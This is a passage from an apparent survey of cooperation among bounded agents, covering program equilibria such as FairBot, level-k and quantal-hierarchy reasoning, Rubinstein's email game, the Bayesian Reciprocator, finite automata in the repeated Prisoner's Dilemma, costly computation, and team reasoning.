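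Cooperation between these programs requires complete transparency when the caution level is 100%, but not always at lower levels. However, a program that accepts less than certainty can be exploited, because its actual partner may be one to which it assigned a low probability. Each program also had a known list of eight possible partners, all of which it could analyse. The single sharp threshold also depends on the assumption that the proofs needed for the undecided pairings do not fit within the limit.

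### Different logics and different methods

Two FairBots don't need to use the same proof system to cooperate. According to Barasz and colleagues, they will cooperate if both systems can prove everything that some common system proves, Löb's theorem applies to that common system, and the common system can prove that both systems extend it in this way. The two systems may even contradict each other. The FairBots would still cooperate if one used Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other used Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent.

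But a false axiom can lead a FairBot to cooperate with a program that defects. Suppose Alice's FairBot uses the second system, and Bob submits an idealised program that cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. Assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, Bob's program defects. Alice's program can prove from its false axiom that Bob's will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0. This can't happen if Bob's program is certain to halt. Peano Arithmetic can prove what a halting program outputs by retracing its steps, so a system that also proved a different output would be inconsistent. Alice's system therefore only has to be consistent to protect her from this mistake against ordinary bounded programs.

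A player that relies on proof can cooperate with one that relies on simulation, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). To see why, suppose Alice submits a FairBot that looks for a proof that Bob's program will cooperate whatever random numbers it draws. Bob submits Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates immediately or runs Alice's program and copies its move. Let A be "Alice's program cooperates" and B be "Bob's program cooperates whatever numbers it draws".

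Let A and B mean that Alice's and Bob's programs cooperate, and let □B mean that B has a proof. Alice's program follows FairBot's rule, cooperating if it finds a proof that Bob's program cooperates, so □B → A. Bob's program cooperates if Alice's does, whether or not it runs hers, so A → B. Together these prove □B → B, and by Löb's theorem B has a proof. Alice's program finds that proof and cooperates, so Bob's does too.

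Limited time makes this harder. When Bob's program doesn't cooperate immediately, it has to run Alice's entire proof search. If it defects when it reaches a time limit, it may defect before her search finishes. B is then false, so her search fails and she defects.

Not every simulating program is compatible with FairBot, even with plenty of time. Duclaux and colleagues include DBot, which runs its partner against a constant defector and then does the opposite of what the partner did. FairBot defects against a constant defector, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. But FairBot can prove this only by proving that its own search against the constant defector fails. The pairing of FairBot and DBot is one of the nine undecided ones. Either both programs cooperate, or FairBot defects and DBot gets 0.

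FairBot and a copy-checker always defect against each other because their texts differ. FairBot can cooperate with a wider range of programs than a copy-checker can, but it still needs partners that it can prove will cooperate in return.

### Selecting the good outcome

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when programs can prove things about each other, because both players can submit programs that always defect. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs to see which equilibrium they would reach. A program's share of the population grew whenever its payoff was above average. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. All 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one with a final share of at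 least 15%.

FairBot has an advantage in such a population because it cooperates with other FairBots and defectors can't exploit it. The result held up fairly well under different assumptions. The share of populations where it occurred fell to 97.5% when the researchers added two programs that each cooperate with everybody except one named program. Without those programs, the share fell to 95.9% when they assumed that the undecided pairings end in cooperation. The simulations show how cooperation could spread among programs that compete repeatedly, but a player who chooses a program only once can't use them to predict what the other player will choose.

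In the stag hunt, a version of FairBot hunts stag if it can prove that its partner will, and otherwise hunts hare. By the same argument as before, two such programs hunt stag and get 4 each. Each program relies on a proof instead of the 75% confidence that a player would otherwise need to hunt stag, and neither ever hunts stag alone.

In Hi-Lo, the result depends on which action the programs play only with a proof. If both programs play Hi when they can prove that the other will, and Lo otherwise, they play Hi and get 2 each. If both play Lo when they can prove that the other will, and Hi otherwise, they play Lo and get 1 each. The second pair is not an equilibrium, because Bob could switch to a program that always plays Hi. Alice's program would then find no proof that he plays Lo, so it would play Hi too.

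If Alice submits a program of the first kind and Bob one of the second, they are in the same position as FairBot and CupodBot. Neither finds a proof, so Alice plays Lo, Bob plays Hi, and both get nothing. Barasz and colleagues list such coordination games among their open problems. They note that programs like FairBot turn any finite game into a problem of coordination or bargaining, but don't show how to solve that problem.

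## Limited memory and simplified models of the partner

Simulation and proof both require access to the partner's program, which a bounded agent often lacks. The agent can instead use a simplified model of its partner to predict what the partner will do. Theorists have also modeled the players themselves as simple, so that they can't carry out the plans that would undermine cooperation.

### Thinking one step further than the partner

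Level-k reasoning ends the regress by assuming that the partner takes fewer steps of reasoning. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) describes the usual version, in which a level-0 player chooses every action with equal probability. A level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. A level-5 player needs only five short calculations and doesn't have to know anything about the partner's program.

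| Game | Expected payoffs against a random partner | Choice at level 1 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate 1, defect 2 | Defect |
| Hi-Lo | Hi 1, Lo 0.5 | Hi |
| Stag hunt | Stag 2, hare 3 | Hare |

Every level above 0 makes the same choice, because defection, Hi and hare are each the best response to themselves.

In Hi-Lo, this gives Hi, the answer that Nash equilibrium could not single out. But the result depends on how level-0 players play. If they chose Hi less than a third of the time, every higher level would play Lo. In the stag hunt, if they hunted stag more than 75% of the time, every higher level would hunt stag. Level-0 players are imaginary players who don't reason, and there is no justification in the theory for assuming that they choose at random.

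In cognitive-hierarchy models, a player expects partners from all lower levels, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. If τ is 1.5, a level-2 player expects to meet level 0 with probability 40% and level 1 with probability 60%. That player expects Hi 80% of the time in Hi-Lo and stag 20% of the time in the stag hunt, so it still chooses Hi in the first game and hare in the second.

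Both models have trouble with two equally capable players. If Alice and Bob are both at level 2 in the level-k model, each wrongly believes that the other is at level 1. In the three games here the mistake does no harm, because levels 1 and 2 act alike. It matters more in matching pennies, where Alice wins if the coins match. Suppose level-0 players show heads. A level-1 Bob would show tails to avoid matching, so a level-2 Alice shows tails. A level-1 Alice would show heads, so a level-2 Bob also shows tails. The coins match, and Bob loses because he expected Alice to show heads. He could move up a level, but his new belief would be correct only until Alice did the same. Level-k reasoning takes little computation, but it fails the consistency test for players of equal ability, for whom the regress is hardest to avoid.

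Evans and Prokopenko's own model, the Quantal Hierarchy, adds mistakes. A player starts with default probabilities for the actions, multiplies each one by *e*^(β*U*), where *U* is the action's payoff, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how much information the player can process. Against a random partner in the stag hunt, with equal default probabilities, a player hunts stag 50% of the time if β is 0, 27% if β is 1 and less than 1% if β is 5. A second number, γ, sets how much β shrinks at each deeper step of "what will they think I think", so the chain of reasoning fades out instead of stopping at a fixed level.

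With an unlimited β and γ equal to 1, the model reproduces equilibrium play. When γ is below 1, a player still assumes that others can process less information than the player can, so two equal players underestimate each other. Evans and Prokopenko designed the model to fit how people behave, including their errors. This false belief suits that purpose, but it makes the model flawed as advice to a player who wants to judge the partner correctly, and level-k reasoning has the same flaw.

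### A hundred messages and no common knowledge

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, is a well-known case in which many levels of mutual knowledge are not nearly as good as infinitely many. A bounded agent therefore cannot assume that a few levels are enough. The version here uses the stag hunt.

There is a stag in the forest with probability 1/2. If there is none, anyone who hunts stag gets 0, while hunting hare still yields 3. Only Alice can see whether there is a stag. If there is, her computer sends Bob a message. His computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses what to hunt.

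1. If Alice's computer sent nothing, there is no stag, and she hunts hare.
2. If Bob's computer sent nothing, either there is no stag or Alice's first message got lost. The chance that there is a stag is only about 1%, so he hunts hare.
3. Suppose Alice's computer sent one message. Either that message got lost, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost. The first loss is slightly more likely (50.25%), because the second could happen only if the first did not. So Alice thinks it more likely than not that Bob's computer sent nothing and that he hunts hare. Hunting stag is worth at most 4 × 0.4975 = 1.99 to her, so she hunts hare.
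4. If Bob's computer sent one message, he reasons in the same way about Alice, and he hunts hare too.

The same argument extends to every number of messages. When there is a stag, the computers send 100 messages on average. The players therefore usually have dozens of levels of knowledge about the stag, but they still hunt hare. If the stag's presence were common knowledge, hunting it together would be an equilibrium.

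The danger comes from both the payoffs and the messages. At step 3, Alice needs to be 75% confident in Bob but can't reach even 50%. In Hi-Lo she would need only 33%. If Bob learned from the messages that Hi was worth playing, it would be an equilibrium for both players to choose Hi whenever their own computer had sent at least one message.

Limited reasoning can also let the hunters cooperate. Suppose that level-0 players hunt stag whenever they know there is one. Each extra level of reasoning then extends the doubt to at most one more message count. After a long exchange, players who think three levels ahead stop reasoning before the doubt extends to their own message count, so they hunt stag.

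Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replied, also in 1989, with a better measure of closeness to common knowledge. An agent can't check "everyone knows that everyone knows" one level at a time, but an equivalent definition avoids the endless list. Call an event public if everyone knows about it whenever it happens. A fact is common knowledge once a public event that guarantees it has happened, such as an announcement to both players in the same room. Monderer and Samet replaced knowledge with belief, so an event is nearly public if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A fact is "common *p*-belief" once a nearly public event that guarantees it has happened. They proved that when the payoffs of a game are common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1, players can behave almost as they would if the payoffs were common knowledge.

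The long exchange of messages doesn't produce common belief at 75%, or even at 50%. Any event that guarantees a stag includes a case where the computers sent the fewest messages. In that case, one player thinks it more likely than not that they sent even fewer, so that player doubts that the event has happened.

Without the confirmations, Alice's computer sends a single message. If it arrives, Bob knows that there is a stag and that Alice has seen it. Alice is 99% sure that it arrived, so the event "there is a stag and Bob got the message" is common belief at 99%. Alice can hunt stag whenever she sees one, for an expected payoff of 3.96, and Bob can join her whenever he gets the message. This is an equilibrium because neither gains by changing. The confirmations gave the players more levels of knowledge but made cooperation impossible. This is fairly good news for bounded agents, because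 they need only one event that both are very likely to have noticed, and they can ignore the higher levels of knowledge. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium too.

### Guessing what kind of player the partner is

A player who meets the partner repeatedly can learn about them instead of assuming a fixed level. One standard framework for this is the interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models an agent that acts over time without seeing the whole state of the world. In the interactive version, the agent is also uncertain about the other agents' minds. Alice assigns probabilities to what Bob believes and wants, including what he believes about her, and updates them as she watches him act. To make this computable, the nesting has to stop at a fixed depth, where the innermost agent doesn't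 model anybody. The top agent therefore again assumes that its partner is shallower than itself. The amount of computation also grows quickly with depth. With three possible types at each of five levels, there are 3⁵ = 243 chains of models to track.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, found a way to do without the nesting. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses the action that maximises

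*own payoff* + *b* × *partner's payoff*,

where *b* is its current probability that the partner follows this same rule. With more than two players, it adds a term of this kind for each of the others. An agent that is certain it has met its own kind cares about the partner's payoff as much as its own, and an agent that is certain it has not cares only about its own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, so the agent cooperates if *b* is above 1/2. In the stag hunt, caring about the partner lowers how confident the agent must be that the partner will hunt stag before it does the same, from 75% when *b* is 0 to 50% when *b* is 1/2 and 37.5% when *b* is 1. The rule changes nothing in Hi-Lo because both players always get the same payoff, so the agent still wants to match whatever it expects the partner to play.

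The agent learns *b* by watching what players do. It starts by giving its own type a probability of 1/2 and dividing the rest equally among the other types in the population. In the simplest case, these are a Selfish player, which values only its own payoff, and an Altruistic player, which always values everybody's payoff equally. After each action, the agent calculates how likely each type was to take it, allowing for a small chance that the player did so by mistake, and updates by Bayes' rule.

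Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a donor can keep 1 or spend it to give the receiver 3. Suppose Alice is the donor, there have been no earlier interactions, and actions go wrong 2.5% of the time. A Reciprocator or an Altruistic player would give, so if Alice keeps the money, Bob raises his probability that she is Selfish from 25% to about 96%. He values her payoff at 2.5% of his own and gives her nothing when his turn comes.

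Now suppose Bob kept the money first. A Reciprocator who saw this would think he is Selfish and refuse to help him. If Alice keeps the money in return, Bob concludes that she is a Reciprocator with probability 66% and Selfish with probability 33%, so the same action now counts in her favour. Tit for tat can't make this distinction because it responds only to the partner's actions, not the reasons for them.

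To draw that conclusion, Bob needs to know what Alice believed about him, which seems to restart the regress. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two players have common knowledge of what both have seen. Bob can then calculate what an outsider would believe after seeing only those shared events, and use that as his model of Alice's beliefs. Alice does the same calculation from the same events and gets the same answer, so one set of beliefs replaces the regress. If interactions are private, or if everybody sees everything, the amount an agent must track grows only in proportion to the number of players. In the worst case, when every possible group has seen something different, it doubles with each extra player.

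### The tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated evolution. At each step, a randomly chosen player copied the type of another player, usually a successful one, or occasionally switched to a random type. Each encounter was a new game. A donor either did nothing or chose among several options, which reduced its own payoff by different amounts and helped different players. Simple strategies such as tit for tat can't play in this setting because no option is labeled "cooperate".

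The population had ten players, the typical cost was 1 and the error rate was 2.5%. When pairs met for one or two rounds, Selfish players did best. With three or more rounds, the Reciprocator was the most common type. In nine-round games, it beat the Selfish type as long as the error rate was below 30%.

In another set of simulations, no pair met twice, but other players could watch. The Selfish type won when observation was rare, and the Reciprocator won when it was common. Observers also learned faster than partners did, because an Altruistic player reveals its type by helping someone whom everyone knows to be Selfish. When everybody was watching, cooperation survived even with more than 20% of actions going wrong. It was much more fragile when players misperceived actions, and Selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong. This fits how the agent avoids the regress, which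 is by assuming that everybody saw the same thing. A player who misperceives an action still makes that assumption, even though its beliefs now differ from the other players'.

The researchers also entered the Reciprocator in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against established strategies, including tit for tat, a more generous version of it, and strategies that extort their partners. Without the Reciprocator, permanent defection was the most common strategy except when errors were rare and cooperation was very profitable. The cooperative strategies collapsed once more than 10% of actions went wrong. The Reciprocator still came first at two to three times that error rate, because it treats an isolated defection by a trusted partner as probably accidental. The same settings worked whether the players moved simultaneously or in turn, whereas the best simple strategy had differed between the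 two versions. Very short or very noisy games still ended in defection.

These results are strong for a method that needs little computation, but the tournament gave the agent two advantages. Its prior covered exactly the types that were taking part, so it had the grain of truth, and the Selfish competitors maximised their payoff only in the current game. A selfish player that planned ahead could act like a Reciprocator to build trust, then defect in the last rounds. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but this player would adopt it only for a while.

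The agent is also less open to different partners than its name suggests. It cares only about its own type, so its utility rule makes it defect on a partner it has recognised as tit for tat, even though cooperating would benefit both over time. In a single, unobserved Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, a starting *b* of exactly 1/2 leaves it indifferent, so it picks at random. The rule gives agents a reason to cooperate with their own kind, but they still need some history to identify it.

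### Machines that cannot count to the last round

If the players are simple enough, they may not need a good model of each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated exactly 20 times, players with unlimited reasoning ability defect in every round, by the same backward reasoning that ruled out cooperation with a fixed number of nested simulations.

A finite automaton is a simple machine for playing repeated games. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines it by a finite set of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that picks the next state from the current one and the partner's last action. Its size is the number of states. A machine that always defects needs one state, while tit for tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

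Against tit for tat, cooperating in any of the first 19 rounds lowers the player's payoff by 1 in that round and raises it by 2 in the next, while cooperating in round 20 only lowers it by 1. The best plan is therefore to cooperate 19 times and then defect, for a total of 41. Cooperating in all 20 rounds earns 40, and every remaining plan earns 40 or less.

The winning plan needs a machine with 20 states, which is enough to count the rounds. Tit for tat cooperates in every round before the last, so the machine playing against it gets the same input each time, and its next state depends only on its current one. With 19 or fewer states, it would have to be in the same state in two of the 20 rounds, say rounds 5 and 12. It would then repeat itself, making the same move eight rounds after each, in rounds 13 and 20. A machine that defects in round 20 would therefore have defected earlier as well.

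In a 20-round game where neither player can use more than 19 states, two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium and cooperate in every round. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the general condition that the machines have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. The players still want the highest payoff they can get and know when the game ends, but they lack the memory to exploit that knowledge. According to Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, John Nash made a similar point in 1950 about a 100-round experiment, remarking that nobody could really carry the backward reasoning through so long a game.

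### How large the machines can be

A limit of 19 states for 20 rounds is severe, but Neyman's theorem, published in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also covers much looser limits. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and both machines' size limits lie between *T*^(1/*k*) and *T*^*k*, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff for mutual cooperation. The machines can therefore have far more states than there are rounds. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) gives the example of a million states for 100 rounds.

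Such a machine could easily count to 100, but in these equilibria the players follow a pattern of moves so complicated that tracking it uses up the states they would need for counting. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such a pattern will collapse if there is any noise. The objection seems right for practical design. Two tit-for-tat machines that are too small to count need no such pattern, although a single mistaken move will disrupt them as well.

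The first of two results that Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis added in 1994 extends Neyman's theorem to other games and outcomes. In Neyman's later, more general version, it is enough for the smaller machine's size limit to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The other machine can be any size. As the game gets longer, the players can then come as close as they like to any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than they can secure alone.

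*Computer Science and Game Theory* also reports their second result, that if both machines may have at least 2^(*n*−1) states in a game of *n* rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. That is 524,288 states for 20 rounds and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. An ordinary computer can reach even the second number, because 99 bits of memory have 2⁹⁹ possible states. Real players therefore don't automatically fall below this threshold, and something else has to keep their machines small. The theorems that guarantee cooperation also apply only to sufficiently long games, and they don't settle what happens with, say, 1,000 states and 20 rounds.

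The memory bound makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two machines that always defect are still in equilibrium whatever the bound. The bound has no effect on a game played once, since even a machine with a single state can defect.

All these results also assume that the players choose their machines before the game and don't change them during play. Skyrms points out that if the players can recalculate at every stage, they may cooperate at first and defect near the end. A machine that can't count to 20 doesn't prevent this if its owner can count the rounds and replace it in round 20. The results are therefore more convincing for artificial agents whose designers fix the program in advance. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, hold that artificial agents in general should be judged by their programs. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its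 program is the best one that its hardware can run in its environment, and they cite Neyman's theorem as an example of what becomes possible when one chooses programs instead of actions.

A small preference for simplicity can undo the cooperation that a size limit permits. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who want the highest average payoff and, among machines that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. Suppose two such players, Alice and Bob, use tit for tat. Both always cooperate, so neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Alice can delete hers without losing anything, which leaves a machine that always cooperates. Bob's best response is then to defect. Rubinstein shows that cooperation can't be the outcome if the choice of machine must remain optimal at every stage of the game. However, Hernández and Solan (2014),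 in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players may randomise between machines, they can again reach every feasible outcome that gives each at least the payoff they can guarantee themselves.

### Forgetful partners and common interests

Aumann and Sorin looked for conditions under which every equilibrium is good, not just conditions under which cooperation is possible. Their opening example is a game with the same payoffs as Hi-Lo, where always playing Lo is still an equilibrium if the game is only repeated.

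Their theorem covers two-player games with common interests, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. Hi-Lo and the stag hunt qualify, but the Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because a player who defects alone gets 3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. The players repeat the game many times. Each is nearly sure that the partner is rational, but assigns a small probability to the partner being a machine with bounded recall, whose action depends only on the last few moves it has seen. The possible machines must include all those that play the same action forever. Under these conditions, there are equilibria in which neither player randomises, and all of them give average payoffs close to those of the best outcome.

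To see why, suppose Alice and Bob are stuck on Lo in a game of 100 rounds. Alice starts playing Hi every time. Bob concludes that he is playing one of the machines, investigates, and discovers that he should play Hi too. If this takes ten rounds, Alice gets nothing in those rounds and 2 in each of the remaining 90, for a total of 180 instead of 100. She gains by switching, so playing Lo forever is not an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the same plan earns her 360 instead of 300.

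The bound on recall matters because Bob has to be willing to experiment. If he thinks Alice may be a machine that punishes a single wrong move forever, he may prefer to stay with what he knows. Aumann and Sorin report an early conjecture that limiting the machines' size would be enough, but it turned out to be false. Limiting size doesn't limit recall, since a machine needs only two states to cooperate until its partner's first defection and then defect forever.

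An older result shows that the outcome depends heavily on which machines the players think possible. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proved in 1982 that cooperation can last for most of a long but finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if there is a small chance that one player is a tit-for-tat machine. A rational player then gains by acting like that machine. Aumann and Sorin admire the result but object that its conclusion, tit for tat, is already in its assumptions. Their own theorem allows a much wider range of machines.

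This result comes closer than any earlier one to passing the selection test, since it explains why players should end up at Hi and at stag. It has two serious restrictions. It fails if the players may randomise, because each is then unsure what the other will do, and this doubt can be self-fulfilling. Aumann and Sorin also see no hope of a similar result for a game played once, in which Alice has no time to teach Bob anything.

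### When computation has a price

A model that limits a player to 19 states lets it use all 19 without penalty but never a twentieth. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, instead let players choose any program and subtract the cost of running it from their payoff. In their first example, a player earns $2 for saying correctly whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and can take $1 for giving up. Under ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. When computation has a cost, the player should give up once finding the answer costs more than the extra dollar it would earn.

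*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) applies this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Defecting in the last round requires a player to keep track of the round number, which takes memory. In the 20-round game, this defection gains the player 1. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, that gain is worth only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, at the start. If the extra memory reduces a player's payoff by more than this, the player does better with tit for tat. This explanation doesn't need the elaborate patterns that very large automata require, but it assumes that the memory tit for tat uses doesn't reduce the payoff. If it did, each player would do better by cooperating unconditionally, and the problem that Rubinstein found would return.

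Deducting points for computation can also remove equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is normally for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Halpern and Pass suppose that a player loses 2 points for using a program that randomises and 1 point for using one that doesn't. Against any partner, the best single action then earns at least as much in the game as randomising, with a smaller deduction, so neither player randomises. But for any pair of fixed actions, at least one player would gain by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. They show that the deduction for randomising is essentially what causes this, and that an equilibrium exists in a broad class of games when randomising carries no deduction. Pure coordination games are less vulnerable, because two programs that simply output Hi need almost no computation and neither player has a reason to change.

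Halpern and Pass assume that players already know what resources every program uses and which program is best for them, and they don't count the effort of finding out. They defend this assumption for players with enough experience of the game. A newcomer, however, needs computation to choose a program, and more computation to decide how much effort to put into that choice. Evans and Prokopenko describe the same sequence, in which a player can always either act or calculate further, and note that Barton Lipman asked in 1991 whether it ever converges. A bounded agent can use these methods to escape the regress about its partner and still face one about its own thinking.

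## Reasoning as a team and imagined bargaining

Theories of team reasoning and imagined bargaining start from the joint outcome, whereas simulation, proof search and simplified models are all ways to predict what the partner will do. In team reasoning, each player works out which pair of actions would be best for the two of them. In imagined bargaining, each works out which pair they would agree on if they could talk. Each player then does their own part. In a small game this takes very little computation, but it works only if both players arrive at the same pair.

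Hi-Lo prompted much of this work because reasoning about best responses doesn't determine which option to play. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call one argument for playing Hi fallacious. In this argument, Alice knows nothing about Bob, so she gives each of his options a probability of 1/2 and plays Hi, as a level-1 player does. If the argument were sound, Bob could follow it too and would know that Alice was certain to play Hi. He would then be certain to play Hi himself, which contradicts the assumption that he was equally likely to play either option.

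John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed adding a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. The rule gives the right answer without explaining why it is right. Harsanyi later gave up the rule because of an argument by Robert Aumann. In Aumann's stag hunt, a lone hare hunter gets 8 but two hare hunters get only 7 each, so even a player who means to hunt hare wants the partner to hunt stag. A promise to hunt stag therefore carries no information. The argument is weaker for the stag hunt used here, where a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does and so has nothing to gain from a false promise.

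### A schema for team reasoning

In team reasoning, a player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" Several philosophers and economists have proposed versions of it, notably Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, write it out as an argument with explicit premises. Let S be a group, and let U be a function that gives each outcome a number measuring how well it serves the group's objective. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

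1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S, which means thinking of S as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.
5. Therefore, I should do my part of A.

Ordinary individual reasoning is team reasoning in which the team S has one member, so Gold and Sugden hold that the two are equally valid.

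In symmetric games, a natural choice for U is the average of the two players' payoffs.

| Game | Both X | One X, one Y | Both Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (X = cooperate) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Hi-Lo (X = Hi) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag hunt (X = stag) | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |

In Hi-Lo, the average payoff is highest when both players play Hi, so each player should play Hi. This conclusion is unconditional, whereas under best-response reasoning Alice should play Hi only if Bob will, and that condition starts the regress. By the same argument, team reasoners hunt stag in the Stag Hunt and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

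To reason as a team, players have to change their view of who is acting, as well as what they want. If each player cares about the average but still chooses as an individual, both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because cooperating raises the average whatever the partner does. But, like the Bayesian Reciprocator's rule, caring about the average changes nothing in Hi-Lo, and in the stag hunt it leaves both hunting hare as an equilibrium. Gold and Sugden give a Prisoner's Dilemma that has the same problem. Two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 6 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. If both players care only about the average, they face a game much like Hi-Lo, with 8 for both cooperating, 6 for both defecting and 5 for a mismatch.

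### When the partner may not think as a team

The second premise is a lot to assume about a stranger. In Bacharach's theory, whether a player identifies with the group depends on how they see the game, much as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that both do better by cooperating may see a problem "for us", while one who notices the chance of a double-cross may see a problem "for me".

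Suppose each player independently adopts the "we" frame with probability ω, and those who adopt it know ω. They look for the plan that is best for the pair, given that only players in the frame will follow it.

In the stag hunt, assume that players outside the frame hunt hare. If the plan is to hunt stag, there are three cases. Both players are in the frame with probability ω² and average 4. Exactly one is with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and they average 1.5. Neither is with probability (1 − ω)², and they average 3. The expected average is

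4ω² + 3ω(1 − ω) + 3(1 − ω)² = 3 + ω(4ω − 3).

Hunting hare gives 3, so stag is the better plan exactly when ω is greater than 3/4. (A plan in which only one of them hunts stag is always worse than hare.)

An individual reasoner in this game also needs 75% confidence, but that confidence must be that Bob will hunt stag, which depends on Bob's estimate of Alice. For a team reasoner, ω is the probability that Bob sees the game as a shared problem. Whether he sees it that way doesn't depend on his predicting Alice's choice, so the regress of estimates stops.

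Bacharach explains how players know ω by claiming that somebody who comes to see the game as "ours" also gets a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. This psychological claim matters because players with different estimates of ω can fail to coordinate. If Alice's estimate is 80% and Bob's is 70%, she hunts stag and he hunts hare. The result also depends on what players outside the frame are assumed to do. They have a clear reason to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but individual reasoning doesn't settle what they should do in the stag hunt. If they chose at random there, stag would be the better plan for the team at any value of ω.

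The theory does poorly on safety. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a lone cooperator raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.5, so the best plan is to cooperate however small ω is. If ω is 1%, Alice cooperates with a partner who will almost certainly defect, and her expected payoff is 0.02 instead of the 1.02 she would get on average by defecting. With Gold and Sugden's payoffs, a lone cooperator lowers the average, and cooperation is the better plan only if ω is above 1/2.

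Sugden's version protects her better. A player does their part only if the members have reason to believe that the others identify with the group, share its objective and accept this same way of reasoning. The condition refers to itself, but Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it, which they can do one at a time without any circularity. The assurance might come from public promises or from long experience of a custom, such as giving directions to strangers. Under this condition, though, two players with no promises and no shared history may have no grounds to act as a team, even in Hi-Lo.

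### Who belongs to the team and what it wants

The schema takes the group as given, and theorists disagree about where it comes from. In Donald Regan's moral theory, everyone ought to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best consequences for all. On Margaret Gilbert's account, people form a group by openly committing themselves to each other. Bacharach's players cannot choose their team, because they cannot choose how they perceive a game. The answer can change who is in the group, and therefore what a team reasoner does. For example, two shops that keep their prices high are cooperating if the team is only the two shops, but not if it includes their customers.

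Ken Binmore objects that cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma can only come from "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so a player who prefers to cooperate has different payoffs and is playing a different game. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs show what each player wants *as an individual agent*. A player who reasons as part of a team pursues the team's objective, and the individual payoffs don't determine what that requires.

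This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't give a self-interested player a reason to join the team. Gold and Colman argue that choosing the jointly best outcome can be rational for a player who identifies with the group. They also look for an argument that identifying with the group is itself rational, but find problems they call "probably insuperable" and suggest basing group identification on morality instead. The lack of a self-interested reason matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in Hi-Lo and the stag hunt, a player who expects the partner to follow the team plan also does best individually by following it.

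Another difficulty is that team reasoning could justify any Pareto-optimal outcome, given a suitable choice of U. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice cooperating while Bob defects is Pareto-optimal, because every alternative is worse for Bob. If U counts Bob's payoff three times as heavily as Alice's, this outcome scores 9, against 8 for mutual cooperation, so under the schema Alice should let Bob exploit her. The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote a definition of team preference as a ranking "revealed in the team's decisions", but this definition cannot guide a team that has not yet made any decisions.

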